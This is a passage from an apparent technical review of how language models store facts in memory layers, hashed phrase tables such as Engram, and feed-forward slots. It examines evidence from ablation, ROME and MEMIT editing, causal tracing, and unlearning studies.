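| Sparse, KL score | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Sparse with adjustable memory strength, first score | 36.9% | 13.5 | 24.5% |
| Sparse with adjustable memory strength, KL score | 37.8% | 13.1 | 22.3% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

The sparse methods forgot less but also learned less, whereas Lin and colleagues had found no such reduction in learning. When the model could adjust the strength of its memory, the KL score gave slightly better medical results but a lower trivia score. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the KL score keeps selecting the same heavily read slots, which may also hold facts needed for the trivia questions. If so, a slot that the model reads often for medicine would also hold unrelated facts.

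The evidence for this is weak. The trivia scores differ by 2.2 percentage points, and each varied by more than one point between runs. Before the medical training, these memory layers had learned only from 50,000 chatbot responses, so most of the model's trivia knowledge was probably in the original parameters, which stayed frozen. A rewritten slot can spoil a correct answer by adding an unhelpful vector, even if the slot never held the fact.

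### Choosing a slot by the sense of a word

In some designs, the model searches only a small part of the memory. In *MoME*, Li, Sigal and Liao (2026) combined a table addressed by token with a learned choice of slots. The current token selects a row of slots, 12 in the model they analysed, and each head uses the residual stream to pick two of them. For example, the word "bank" always leads to the same row, but the model can read different slots depending on whether it means a riverbank or a savings bank.

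Li and colleagues give examples of heads that read different slots for the same word depending on its context. For "bank", one head reads mainly the same slot in two sentences about finance and another slot in a sentence about a canoe. They give similar examples for "python", "apple" and "cell". They selected both the sentences and the heads, so the examples show only that such heads exist.

They also ran a broader test with 670 sentence pairs from Word-in-Context, a dataset that records whether a word has the same sense in both sentences. They compared the slot choices for the word's two occurrences at all 144 combinations of layer and head. At 117 of the 144, the slot weights differed more, on average, when the senses differed. At 110, the two occurrences shared more slots when the senses matched.

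If sense made no difference, about 72 of the 144 heads should come out this way by chance. The heads all processed the same sentences, so the 117 results are not independent. The two groups of pairs share only 81 words and are mostly made up of different ones, so some of the difference could come from the words themselves.

The size of the effect also depends on a second gate, which controls how much of what a head reads enters the rest of the computation. The head with the largest difference in slot weights, 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, had a nearly closed gate. When the researchers gave less weight to cases with small gates, the largest difference was 0.059, in another head. Only 15 of the 144 heads then had a 95% confidence interval above zero, even before correcting for the number of heads tested.

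The analysis doesn't measure whether these choices affect the model's predictions. Li and colleagues also trained a version that chose slots from the token alone, and it predicted text slightly worse (0.7044 bits per byte, compared with 0.6990). Context therefore makes the choice more useful, but the benefit might come from something other than word senses.

### Addresses with readable codes

*Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with an address that the model computes from its residual stream. A learned matrix turns the stream into a list of numbers, and each number becomes 1 if positive and 0 otherwise. Groups of these bits form codes, and the codes at the last two or three positions give the exact row of a table. Because the address doesn't depend on text tokens, the method also works for images.

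In *Lngram v2*, Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could read the codes. They used a vision-language model whose memory has 128 groups of four bits at each of two layers, so each group produces one of 16 codes. They recorded the codes for 7,000 photographs. For each of 3,000 new photographs, they found the ten recorded photographs with the most similar codes and used those ten to predict what the new one showed.

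At the earlier of the two layers, using the codes to predict which objects were in the picture scored 0.274, where 1 is perfect. The same method scored 0.318 with the full vectors from the stream, and predictions from only the image's source and the position within it scored 0.039. The codes therefore kept (0.274 − 0.039)/(0.318 − 0.039), or about 84%, of the readable information. Across three tasks and two layers, this share ranged from 66% to 84%.

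Some single codes also had a meaning. When one code appeared, the chance that the example involved a giraffe rose from 2.4% to 21.7%. Two other codes from the same group of bits were associated with horses and zebras. The researchers selected these and other codes as 15 examples, but they also tested the whole set. Of the 14,002 links between codes and concepts that they could check on new photographs, 9,220 held up.

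Even the giraffe code is wrong most of the time when used as a giraffe detector. The information is spread over many codes. Predictions that combined all 128 groups scored 2 to 12 times as high as those from the single most informative group.

As with probes, the result needs a comparison with random weights. With a random matrix, the probability that two vectors differ in any given bit is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. With 512 bits, even an untrained matrix would therefore give similar pictures similar codes. The codes are also only addresses, so we can learn from them what leads to a row, but not what the row contains.

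To test whether the rows mattered, Zheng and colleagues switched off the memory at both layers. The model's most likely next token changed for 6 of 48 images. In another model, which they had recently assembled from separate vision and language parts, it changed for none. That model also computed addresses and fetched rows at every position, so a complete record of its reads would have listed thousands of slots that hardly affected the output.

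A slot's current triggers can be a poor guide to its content, because the slot can contain what it learned from inputs that no longer lead to it. In the same comparison, the newly assembled model kept changing the vectors from which it computed addresses during training. Between successive saved versions, only 48% of its three-position addresses for image tokens at the deeper layer stayed the same, compared with 79% in the more settled model.

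### Slots that the model writes as it reads

The memory that Zhao and Jones built in January 2026 is the best case for tracing a slot's content to its source, because the model writes to it during use. A log can record which token positions changed each slot. When the model later reads a slot, researchers can use the log to find those positions in the text.

At each token, the layer retrieves a vector v̂, which is a weighted sum of the values in eight slots, and compares it with a target vector v. The target comes from the next token, so a slot learns what followed a certain kind of context. When the layer rewrites its slots after a chunk of text, and only one token in the chunk read slot i, the change to that slot's value is

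ΔVᵢ = g × sᵢ × (v − v̂)

where sᵢ is the slot's weight and g is a gate between 0 and 1. Suppose g is 1. If a single slot has all the weight, the change replaces its value with the target. If eight slots share the weight equally, each changes by an eighth of the gap, and the retrieved vector also moves by only an eighth of the gap, because the layer multiplies each change by one eighth again when it reads.

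This is one likely reason the memory works better after several passes over a text. Zhao and Jones hid five codes, each with a six-digit number, in long passages and then asked the model for one of the numbers. After one pass, accuracy was below 10% in many cases. A second pass raised it above 50%, and further passes above 70%. A six-digit number is almost impossible to guess, so these results are good evidence that the model keeps the content of the passage, although they don't show which slot holds which digits.

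Zhao and Jones report, with visualised examples, that the memory captures informative names and new patterns. Tracing becomes less certain when several tokens in a chunk read the same slot, because the layer averages their changes. The slot then holds a mixture, which later chunks can overwrite. The log still lists every position that contributed, but not how much of each contribution remains.

The gate also controls how much the slots the model reads affect its output. When attention could reach the whole text, the gate settled near zero and the memory hardly improved predictions. The gate opened more often when the researchers limited attention to the last 512 tokens for most of training. Without that limit, a log would still list eight reads at every token, but nearly all of them would have almost no effect on the model's predictions.

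## Slots with a fixed address for a word or phrase

Researchers can tell from the text alone which slots a model reads in a phrase table, but not in a memory layer. The main example of a phrase table is Engram, which Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University published in January 2026.

### From tokens to rows

At each token position, an Engram layer does the following:

1. It converts the most recent tokens to a standard form that ignores differences such as capitals, accents and leading spaces.
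2. It takes the last two tokens as one phrase and the last three as another.
3. Eight hash functions, called heads, each turn each phrase into a row number. Every head has its own table for each phrase length, so the layer fetches 16 rows.
4. It joins the 16 rows end to end into one long vector, e.
5. It multiplies e by two learned matrices to get a key and a value. It compares the key with the residual stream to get the gate, and adds the value, multiplied by the gate, to the stream.

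The first step merges variants of tokens, such as 54 variants of the letter "a", which shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%. It also discards some distinctions that matter for meaning. For example, "May" and "may" lead to the same rows, so the month and the verb have to share them.

Lim and Chieu (2026), in *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module*, write out the hash. For two tokens it is

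row = (b₁h(t₁) ⊕ b₂h(t₂)) mod M

Here h(t) is a fixed number for each token, b₁ and b₂ are fixed multipliers, and M is the number of rows in the table. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. "Mod M" takes the remainder after division by M. With multipliers of 3 and 7 and two very small tables, two phrases might give:

| Phrase | Result of XOR | Row in a table of 13 | Row in a table of 11 |
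|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 5 and 9 | 15 ⊕ 63 = 48 | 9 | 4 |
| Tokens 8 and 2 | 24 ⊕ 14 = 22 | 9 | 0 |

The phrases collide in the first table, where they share row 9, but not in the second. Engram uses several heads for this reason.

The gate is the only part of the lookup that depends on the wider context. It is

gate = σ(norm(h)·norm(k) / √d)

where h is the residual stream, k is the key, d is the number of entries in each, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Apart from learned adjustments, norm gives every vector the length √d, so the gate equals σ(√d × cos θ), where θ is the angle between stream and key. In the 27-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues trained, d is 2,560. A cosine of 0.1 then gives a gate of 0.99, and a cosine of −0.1 gives 0.006. A slight change in the stream can therefore turn a lookup on or off.

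*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on a model it released in September, describes a much larger version. Its two Engram layers hold 196 billion parameters, next to 552 billion in the rest of the model. They also look up four-token phrases, so each fetches 24 rows of 256 numbers, and each head has about 16 million rows to choose from. (This version drops a short convolution, which in the original mixes the result with those of nearby positions.)

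The value is a learned matrix multiplied by the joined rows, so *Let the Gate Decide* writes it as a sum with one term per row. Researchers can compute any row's term separately and apply vocabulary projection to it. But the rows share a gate, which depends on all of them together.

### Sixty phrases to a row

Many phrases share the same address, so knowing a phrase's address doesn't tell us what is stored there. If a billion distinct two-token phrases occur in the training data of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, about 60 of them share each of a head's 16 million rows. The model's 99,092 standardised tokens could form almost 10 billion two-token phrases, or about 600 per row. They could also form enough three-token phrases to put around 60 million on each row, though most of these two- and three-token phrases never occur.

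So each phrase corresponds to a set of rows, each of which it shares with other phrases. Suppose 60 other phrases share a phrase's row in the first table. If the heads scatter phrases independently, the chance that any of the 60 also shares its row in the second table is less than one in 200,000. Training can therefore store information about the phrase in all eight of its rows, while each phrase that shares a row with it by chance usually affects only one. This resembles superposition in the four-slot example, except that here the engineers build in the overlap and choose it at random.

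Reading a phrase table row by row would be a poor way to interpret it, because the phrases that lead to any one row will look like a random selection. Frequent phrases probably shape a shared row most, since training changes the row each time one of its phrases comes up. It makes more sense to start from a phrase and add up the terms from its rows.

Even then, some of the rows belong to shorter phrases. If each word is one token, "Alexander the Great" maps to one set of rows for all three words and another for "the Great", which it shares with "Catherine the Great". Any information in the table that is specific to Alexander has to be in the first set.

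Longer names can exceed the window. Lim and Chieu show that one tokenizer splits "Genghis Khan" into "Gen", "gh", "is" and "Khan", so a table that looks up at most three tokens can't look up the whole name. Another tokenizer splits it into "G", "eng", "his" and "Khan", so the same name has different addresses in different models, and a catalogue of one model's rows doesn't apply to another's. Lim and Chieu propose computing the address from the underlying bytes, so that it doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. In their tests, this performed about as well as the original hash.

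Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FactorEngram*, point out two other consequences of the design. Phrases with similar meanings share rows only if they happen to collide. And a single gate scales the memory's whole contribution, so it can't select one sense of an ambiguous phrase. After "the bank", for example, it can't keep the part about money and suppress the part about rivers.

Their alternative stores, for each phrase, a list of weights on the vectors in a shared dictionary, and each dictionary vector has its own gate. At 340 million parameters, a model using this method predicted text better than one using their reproduction of Engram (a perplexity of 21.3 on Wikipedia text, against 22.3). At a billion parameters, the two were nearly equal, at 15.57 and 15.60 respectively. Such a table might be easier to interpret, since two related phrases could use the same dictionary vector. But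 training doesn't label these vectors, so researchers would still have to find out what each one means.

### Removing the table

To test what their table contributes, Cheng and colleagues set its output to zero and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model kept 29% to 44% of its original scores on factual benchmarks, with the lowest share on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. It kept 81% to 93% on reading comprehension tests, where the answer is in the text provided. The researchers conclude that the table is the model's primary store of factual knowledge.

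They also mention the main problem with this experiment, which is that the rest of the model was trained with the table present. Removing the table takes away whatever it holds, but it also gives the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. The two kinds of test suffered very differently, which is some evidence that this general disruption isn't the whole explanation. But general disruption could also affect them unequally, because it does less harm when the model can copy the answer from the text it is given.

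For comparison, Cheng and colleagues also trained a model of the same size with more experts instead of a table.

| Model | TriviaQA score |
|---|---|
| Trained without a table | 48.8 |
| Trained with a table | 50.7 |
| Trained with a table, which is then switched off | About 15 (29% of 50.7) |

Switching the table off lowers the score by about 36 points, but training without one lowers it by only 2. The model came to rely on the table for facts because it was available, and a model trained without one evidently stores nearly as many elsewhere. The ablation therefore shows how much this model relies on its table. It doesn't show that a model needs a lookup table to store facts, or that a table greatly increases how many it can learn.

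The table also raised the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by 5.0 points, more than it raised the score on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. Cheng and colleagues think that looking up common phrases means the early layers don't have to assemble them, which leaves more layers for other computation. To test this, they compared the two models' vectors for named entities. Those in layer 5 of the model with a table were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the model without one. The logit lens also showed that the predictions of the model with a table approached their final form in earlier layers. Both results fit the explanation, but layers with similar vectors don't necessarily perform the same computation.

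In *Let the Gate Decide*, setting DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's tables to zero lowered the model's score on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and works, from 52.4% to 15.6%. The wrong answers were still well formed.

The same researchers tried a milder intervention that avoids much of the problem with ablation. They compressed the tables to about one bit per number, which keeps every row but makes it less precise. The PopQA score fell by 3.9 points overall, by 6.2 for the least popular quarter of subjects, and by 1.5 for the most popular quarter. When asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the original model correctly named Anthony Burgess, while the model with compressed tables named Ellen Gilchrist, another author.

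The blurring could have lowered accuracy by changing either the gates or the values. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points when the researchers used the compressed rows only for the values, but didn't fall when they used them only to compute the gates. The answer therefore depends on what the rows add to the stream, most of all for subjects that come up rarely. This is better evidence that the table holds specific facts than the larger drop in accuracy from removing the table.

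### When the gates open

Cheng and colleagues published a figure showing the gates as their model processed sample sentences. The gates opened at the last word of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way" and of set phrases such as "By the way". They also opened on Chinese idioms and historical names. The model seems to use its table when a familiar phrase is complete.

However, the model has eight gates at each token, one for each of the four parallel branches of its residual stream in each of its two Engram layers. According to a footnote, not every branch has an interpretable pattern, and the picture shows the gates that best match meaningful phrases. The picture therefore shows that some gates behave this way, but not how many.

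*Let the Gate Decide* reports somewhat different results from measurements over thousands of questions and passages. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gates tend to be small for frequent phrases and larger for rare ones. In the question about *The Pianoplayers*, one branch's gate was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Across 4,000 PopQA questions, rows that came up more than 1,000 times in a reference corpus accounted for 32% of the two-token lookups in the first Engram layer but only 3.8% of the influence, a measure that combines the gate with the size of the row's contribution. Rows that never came up in the corpus accounted for 14% of the lookups and 23% of the influence.

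The correlation between gate and frequency was negative in every layer and kind of text, but it ranged from −0.02 to −0.63, so in some cases frequency barely predicts the gate.

The same row can also contribute much more in one sentence than in another. The researchers measured gate energy, the sum of the squared gates across the four branches. For the phrase "a good", it was 0.0456 in a sentence about the key to a good holiday and 0.0008 in one about a good and clear reason. Because energy scales with the square of the gate, the row's contribution was roughly seven or eight times as large in the first sentence. A researcher can find a phrase's address in the table without an experiment, but has to measure the coefficients because neither the row nor the phrase is enough to predict them.

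### A table that the model learned to ignore

The rows may also contain nothing that the model uses. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two small language models, called Metis-1.6, that one researcher built with a phrase table based on Engram. In the larger model, the table held 1.77 billion parameters and the rest of the model held about 10 billion.

The gates in both models nearly closed during training. The average gate value at each place where the table fed into the model was between 0.0001 and 0.0031 after the main training, and never above 0.0141 after later stages. The table's contribution stayed below 0.85% of the size of the stream it was added to. Deleting the table from the finished larger model slightly improved its loss on a sample of text, from 1.1844 to 1.1838. Vollmer released both models without the table.

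Vollmer suggests two causes. The first layers of these models already combine each token with its three predecessors, so the table may have had little to add. And with only about 1.73 million rows per table, collisions may have made the rows too noisy to use.

The second explanation fits poorly with DeepSeek's results. The configuration of the 27-billion-parameter model lists 2.26 million table entries, not many more than Metis-1.6 has, yet that model came to depend on its table. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the number of entries from about 258,000 to 10 million, and predictions improved steadily as the table grew. However, Metis-1.6 trained on about three times as many tokens as the 27-billion-parameter model, which would bring more distinct phrases and more collisions.

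There is also a difference that Vollmer doesn't list as a cause. In Engram, the gate compares the stream with a key computed from the fetched rows. In Metis-1.6, as Vollmer writes the formula, it compares the stream with a learned vector that is the same for every phrase:

gate = σ(h·v / √d + b)

This gate can respond to the context but not to what the lookup returned. If some rows are useful and others are noise, it can't let through only the useful ones, and keeping it closed may be the best setting. Cheng and colleagues found that removing the context-dependent gate from Engram was one of the changes that hurt it most. None of the three explanations has been tested directly on Metis-1.6.

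A log of row numbers wouldn't show any of this, so anyone who wants to interpret a phrase table's rows should first look at the gates and try deleting the table.

### Writing a fact into known rows

Fixed addresses make it easy to write a chosen fact into a table, which is one way to find out what rows can hold. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) proposes using this to help an assistant remember things about its user. Li trained four small models with Engram tables, the largest with 1.22 billion parameters, and then wrote facts into the tables.

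To store "My favorite spice is" with its answer, Li hashes the last tokens of the phrase to select about 16 rows, then changes only those rows. The quickest method calculates new row values that push the prediction towards the answer. A slower method adjusts the rows with a few steps of gradient descent.

In the largest model, the slower method raised the gate at the end of the phrase from 0.02 to 0.99, while the gates elsewhere stayed at about 0.04. A written row therefore supplies an answer and opens its own gate. It can do both because the layer also computes the key from the rows. The residual stream didn't change at any other position in the 16 test sentences.

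That exact zero holds only if no other phrase in the sentence maps to the same rows. Some phrases in general text do, and the loss on unrelated text rose, but by only 0.00005 bits per byte. Training a separate LoRA for each user raised it by 1.78 bits per byte.

The table's position also affects recall. When Li wrote the same facts into the model's earlier table, recall fell from perfect to about a quarter because the later layers reworked what the rows had added. Cheng and colleagues had found that a single table works best in layer 2, near the start of the model, so the best position for ordinary training is apparently a bad one for inserting an answer directly.

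A written fact is tied to its wording because a question that ends in different tokens leads to different rows. For example, "I love the spice" doesn't retrieve what Li stored under "My favorite spice is". Li therefore wrote the fact again under each expected wording, which gave the right answer to 96.9% of reworded questions. A program that searched a list of the same facts answered 60% to 75% correctly. Storing many facts at once also lowered recall, to 35% with 1,000 facts. Li attributes this drop to interference between rows that the model reads in the same pass. Fewer than 1% of the rows were in use, so hash collisions were not the cause.

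The most informative test used 63 pairs of linked facts, such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex". The model recalled 99.2% of the single facts. Li then asked questions that needed both facts, such as where the user's doctor works.

| Question | Correct |
|---|---|
| About a single stored fact | 99.2% |
| Needs both facts, and ends in the words that trigger the second | 90.6% |
| Needs both facts, and ends in other words | 12.9% |

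Li attributes the few successes in the last row to accidental overlaps in wording. In the middle row, the wording alone leads to the rows that contain "Globex", so the model can answer without identifying the doctor.

The design explains the failure, because the address of the second fact comes from tokens that include "Patel", and the question doesn't contain that name. Even if the model has worked out "Patel" internally, the name exists only in the residual stream, which the hash function doesn't read. The model would have to write "Patel" into the text before the lookup could find the second fact. Li suggests training models to recite facts before reasoning from them.

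Some of the difficulty with indirect questions also comes from outside the table. In another experiment, Li trained one LoRA, shared by all users, to answer questions from facts given in the prompt. With this LoRA and each user's rows, the model answered 44% of indirect questions correctly, roughly twice as many as with the rows alone or with neither.

These experiments show that rows in a phrase table can hold a fact, but not that ordinary training stores the answer itself in a phrase's rows. Training might instead fill the rows with a general description of the phrase that later layers use to work out answers to many different questions. That would fit the finding that a table works best early in the model.

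### Layers that see only the current token

Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, removed both the hashing and the collisions. In their design, from Apple, each feed-forward layer reads the current token's starting vector instead of the residual stream. A block computes

X_next = X + Attention(X) + FF(X₀)

where X is the stream and X₀ is the starting vector. Attention still uses the context, but the feed-forward layer's output depends only on which token it is. The researchers can therefore run every layer on all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary once and store the results as a table.

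A slot in MemoryLLM has exactly 128,256 possible inputs, so its list of triggers and coefficients is complete, whereas a list of trigger examples for an ordinary slot is only a sample. A description such as "days of the week" can therefore be checked against the whole vocabulary and shown to be right or wrong.

A complete table of outputs is still large. The model with about a billion parameters has 24 layers, and each output has 2,048 numbers, so the table contains about 6.3 billion numbers, nearly eight times as many as there are in the feed-forward layers that generate it.

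Jaiswal and colleagues clustered tokens by the similarity of their first-layer coefficients. Some clusters consisted of punctuation marks, others of personal names or places, and others of words with a shared grammatical property. A measure of how well the tokens cluster was high in every layer, though slightly lower in the middle ones.

Similar tokens therefore use similar slots. But the inequality that explained the illusion in BERT applies here too, because similar tokens tend to have similar starting vectors. Some of these clusters would probably appear even in an untrained layer given the trained starting vectors. Running the analysis on such a layer would show how much the keys add.

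The researchers also multiplied the output of all the feed-forward layers by a number below 1 to see which abilities suffered. With a multiplier of 0.5, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 51.6% to 31.7%. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible ending to a description, fell from 37.2% to 33.0%. The researchers count the first as a test of recall and the second as a test of reasoning. The other benchmarks followed the same pattern, and they conclude that these layers matter more for recall than for reasoning.

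There is a difference, but the comparison exaggerates it because the model was already close to guessing on some of the reasoning tests. On Winogrande, which has two options per question, it scored 52.3% before any change and could hardly get worse. Guessing gives about 25% on both ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, and the model lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing on ARC-Easy and about a third on HellaSwag.

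Making the layers readable in this way makes the model worse at predicting text. With 737 million parameters and the same training, MemoryLLM had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary transformer. A MemoryLLM with 1.2 billion parameters reached 20.9, which is still worse than the smaller ordinary model. MemoryLLM does better in a comparison that counts only the parameters it must use for each token, since it can look up the feed-forward outputs instead of computing them. By that count, the 737-million-parameter version has 245 million parameters, and it beat an ordinary model with 265 million.

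A variant called Flex-MemoryLLM recovers most of the loss by letting some of the parameters use the context. Each block gets an extra linear layer that takes the residual stream as input, and the token-only layer is made smaller to compensate. In the version that comes closest to an ordinary model of 1.2 billion parameters, the linear layer has three eighths of the feed-forward parameters. The other five eighths are in the token-only layer, whose outputs researchers can still list for every token. The linear layer, like any other, has no unique set of slots to interpret, and its output depends on everything the model has read.

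## From producing a fact to storing it and knowing it

Researchers who find the slots behind an answer often go on to say that those slots store the fact, or even that the model knows the fact because of them. The argument has three steps:

1. Changing certain slots changes the answer.
2. So those slots store the fact.
3. So the model knows the fact by virtue of those slots.

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls a version of this view the Knowledge Neuron Thesis and argues against it. A component can be needed to produce a fact without storing it, just as cutting a wire in a radio can stop a song that the wire doesn't store. Storing a fact also doesn't guarantee knowing it, since a phone book stores thousands of numbers without knowing any of them.

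### A few neurons rarely change the answer

Switching off about four knowledge neurons in BERT lowers the probability of a fact's correct word, but that word can still be the model's top answer. Niu and colleagues used the same search to find neurons involved in grammar. When they switched those neurons off, BERT's choice changed in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues, in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

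In the study that introduced causal tracing, Meng, Bau and colleagues also tested whether editing knowledge neurons could make GPT-2 XL prefer false answers to true ones. The unedited model already preferred the false answer in 22.2% of cases, and editing its knowledge neurons raised this only to 28.7%. Their own method, which rewrites a whole layer, raised it to 100%. So the evidence that changing slots changes the answer is much stronger for a layer's slots together than for a few of them.

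### Rewriting a layer with ROME and MEMIT

Meng, Bau and colleagues call their method Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats a feed-forward layer's matrix of values as a memory whose input is the complete list of the layer's coefficients. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME works as follows:

1. It runs the model on the name "Space Needle" after various short random texts and averages the coefficients at the name's last token. Call this list k.
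2. It searches for an output vector v* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the subject otherwise stays the same.
3. It changes the layer's values so that k now produces v*, while disturbing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible.

If W is the matrix with one slot's value in each column, the change is

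W_new = W + Λ(S⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((S⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix S, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which coefficients tend to be large together. The vector Λ points from the layer's old output to the new one. "Rank one" means that every slot's value moves along this direction, by a distance that differs from slot to slot.

In the three-slot example, the input (1, 2) gives the coefficients 1, 2 and 0 and the output (2, 2), which favours token C. Suppose we want the output (0, 4), which favours B, and S is the identity matrix. The output has to change by (−2, 2), and kᵀk is 1 + 4 = 5, so Λ is (−0.4, 0.4).

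| Slot | Coefficient | Old value | New value | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | (1.6, 0.4) | (1.6, 0.4) |
| 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 1.8) | (−1.6, 3.6) |
| 3 | 0 | (−3, 1) | (−3, 1) | (0, 0) |

The contributions now add up to (0, 4). Each of the two active slots carries only part of the new association. In GPT-2 XL, the same formula spreads one fact over thousands of slots. A successful edit is therefore evidence about a layer, but it can't show that any particular slot holds a fact.

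After the edit, any other input that activates slot 1 or slot 2 also gets some of the push towards B. Real edits reduce this side effect by using S to steer the change towards combinations of coefficients that are rare in ordinary text.

ROME edits carry over well to new wordings. Across 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer in 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, it preferred that answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It didn't start describing Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in medicine.

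*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a second method, MEMIT, for editing many facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires an exact match for the new fact, whereas MEMIT finds the best overall compromise between old and new associations. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model). After 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J gave the intended answer 96.7% of the time, or 89.7% when the questions were reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it scored 21.0% on the edited facts and 0.9% on unrelated ones.

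MEMIT has trouble with long sequences of edits too. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used it to change up to 2,000 facts one at a time, and the model's answers about similar subjects steadily got worse. Models edited with MEMIT lost just over a third as many earlier edits as those edited with ROME. We'd expect this kind of damage if many facts share the same slots, but also if the layer merely passes on facts from elsewhere and the edits gradually break it.

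### An edit can work where the model doesn't keep the fact

ROME and MEMIT show that feed-forward layers can hold a new fact. The argument also depends on the edited slots being the ones that held the old fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues thought their results supported this, because the best places for editing matched the places causal tracing had picked out. Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18, while tracing had peaked at layer 15.

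Both of those peaks are averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether the match holds for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one through its feed-forward layers. Many facts peaked well outside the early and middle layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, and editing works by overwriting it there, then edits at layer 6 should work best for facts that peak near layer 6.

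Tracing results did little to predict how well ROME could edit a fact. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing result and the success of its edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. This ceiling effect could explain tracing's weak result with ROME, but they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2%, even for erasure, where knowing the location ought to help most.

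Hase and colleagues explain this by suggesting that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Suppose an early layer adds 3 to the score of "Seattle", and an edit makes a later layer add 6 to the score of "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", but the slots that supported "Seattle" are unchanged. Anyone who inferred the old fact's location from the success of this edit would pick the wrong layer.

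This weakens the inference from editing to storage, but it doesn't refute everything Meng, Bau and colleagues proposed. They had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, edits should work in many places. They based this conjecture partly on evidence that swapping layers hardly changes how a transformer behaves. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that swapping layers badly damages it, so they find their own explanation somewhat puzzling.

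The result also doesn't show that tracing is wrong. Tracing measures where the model's internal vectors carry a fact during a normal run, while editing measures where an intervention can change the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that these are different questions. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses the same point to defend tracing as a way of locating knowledge. But if the questions are different, a successful edit can't confirm what tracing found, and much of the literature had used edits as confirmation.

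Niu and colleagues agree with the reassessment of tracing but reject the further conclusion that better understanding a model's mechanism may not help anyone change its behaviour. They think ROME falls short because it edits only feed-forward layers and leaves out attention and the rest of the circuit. Hase and colleagues' experiments can't settle this because they covered only short English prompts, models no larger than GPT-J, and edits to feed-forward layers.

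### Removing a fact or hiding it

Removing a fact may be a better test of storage than rewriting it. If changing certain slots makes a fact disappear, that might suggest the fact was stored in them. Unlearning methods, which train a model to lose particular knowledge, put this idea into practice.

Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The models performed worse on questions about the subject, apparently because the training had changed whether they express the knowledge.

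In the earlier example with two slots for "Paris", a third slot that subtracts 10 from the score of "Paris" would outweigh both. The model would give a different answer, and switching off the third slot would restore "Paris". Asking in another format may also recover a suppressed fact, since a model that fails to write an answer can sometimes still pick it from a list.

The same doubt applies to every ablation that stops a model from producing a fact. To show that the fact is gone, researchers would have to test many wordings and formats, and check that the model needs as much training to relearn the fact as a model that never learned it.

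The evidence of storage is better where training has changed only certain slots, as when Lin and colleagues taught a model trivia through its memory layer. Even then, the rest of the model has to supply the right coefficients and turn the values into words.

### The same search finds neurons for grammar

A group of slots may store what a model needs to complete "The capital of Canada is". Niu and colleagues think the evidence from feed-forward layers doesn't support the further claim that the model knows Ottawa is Canada's capital. They propose that these layers store "token expression patterns", which are regularities in how tokens follow one another.

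They begin their case by comparing facts with grammar. In English, "this" and "that" go with singular nouns, and "these" and "those" go with plural ones. The researchers applied the search for knowledge neurons to BERT's choice between such words, using 283 combinations of a determiner and a noun in 1,000 sentences. The search found one neuron in every combination with "these" or "those", and another in 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". It found neither neuron in combinations of the other grammatical number.

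These results are impressive by the standards researchers had applied to facts. The grammar neurons were about as concentrated as the knowledge neurons for facts and were in the same upper layers. Switching off the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these" and "those", as well as words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several".

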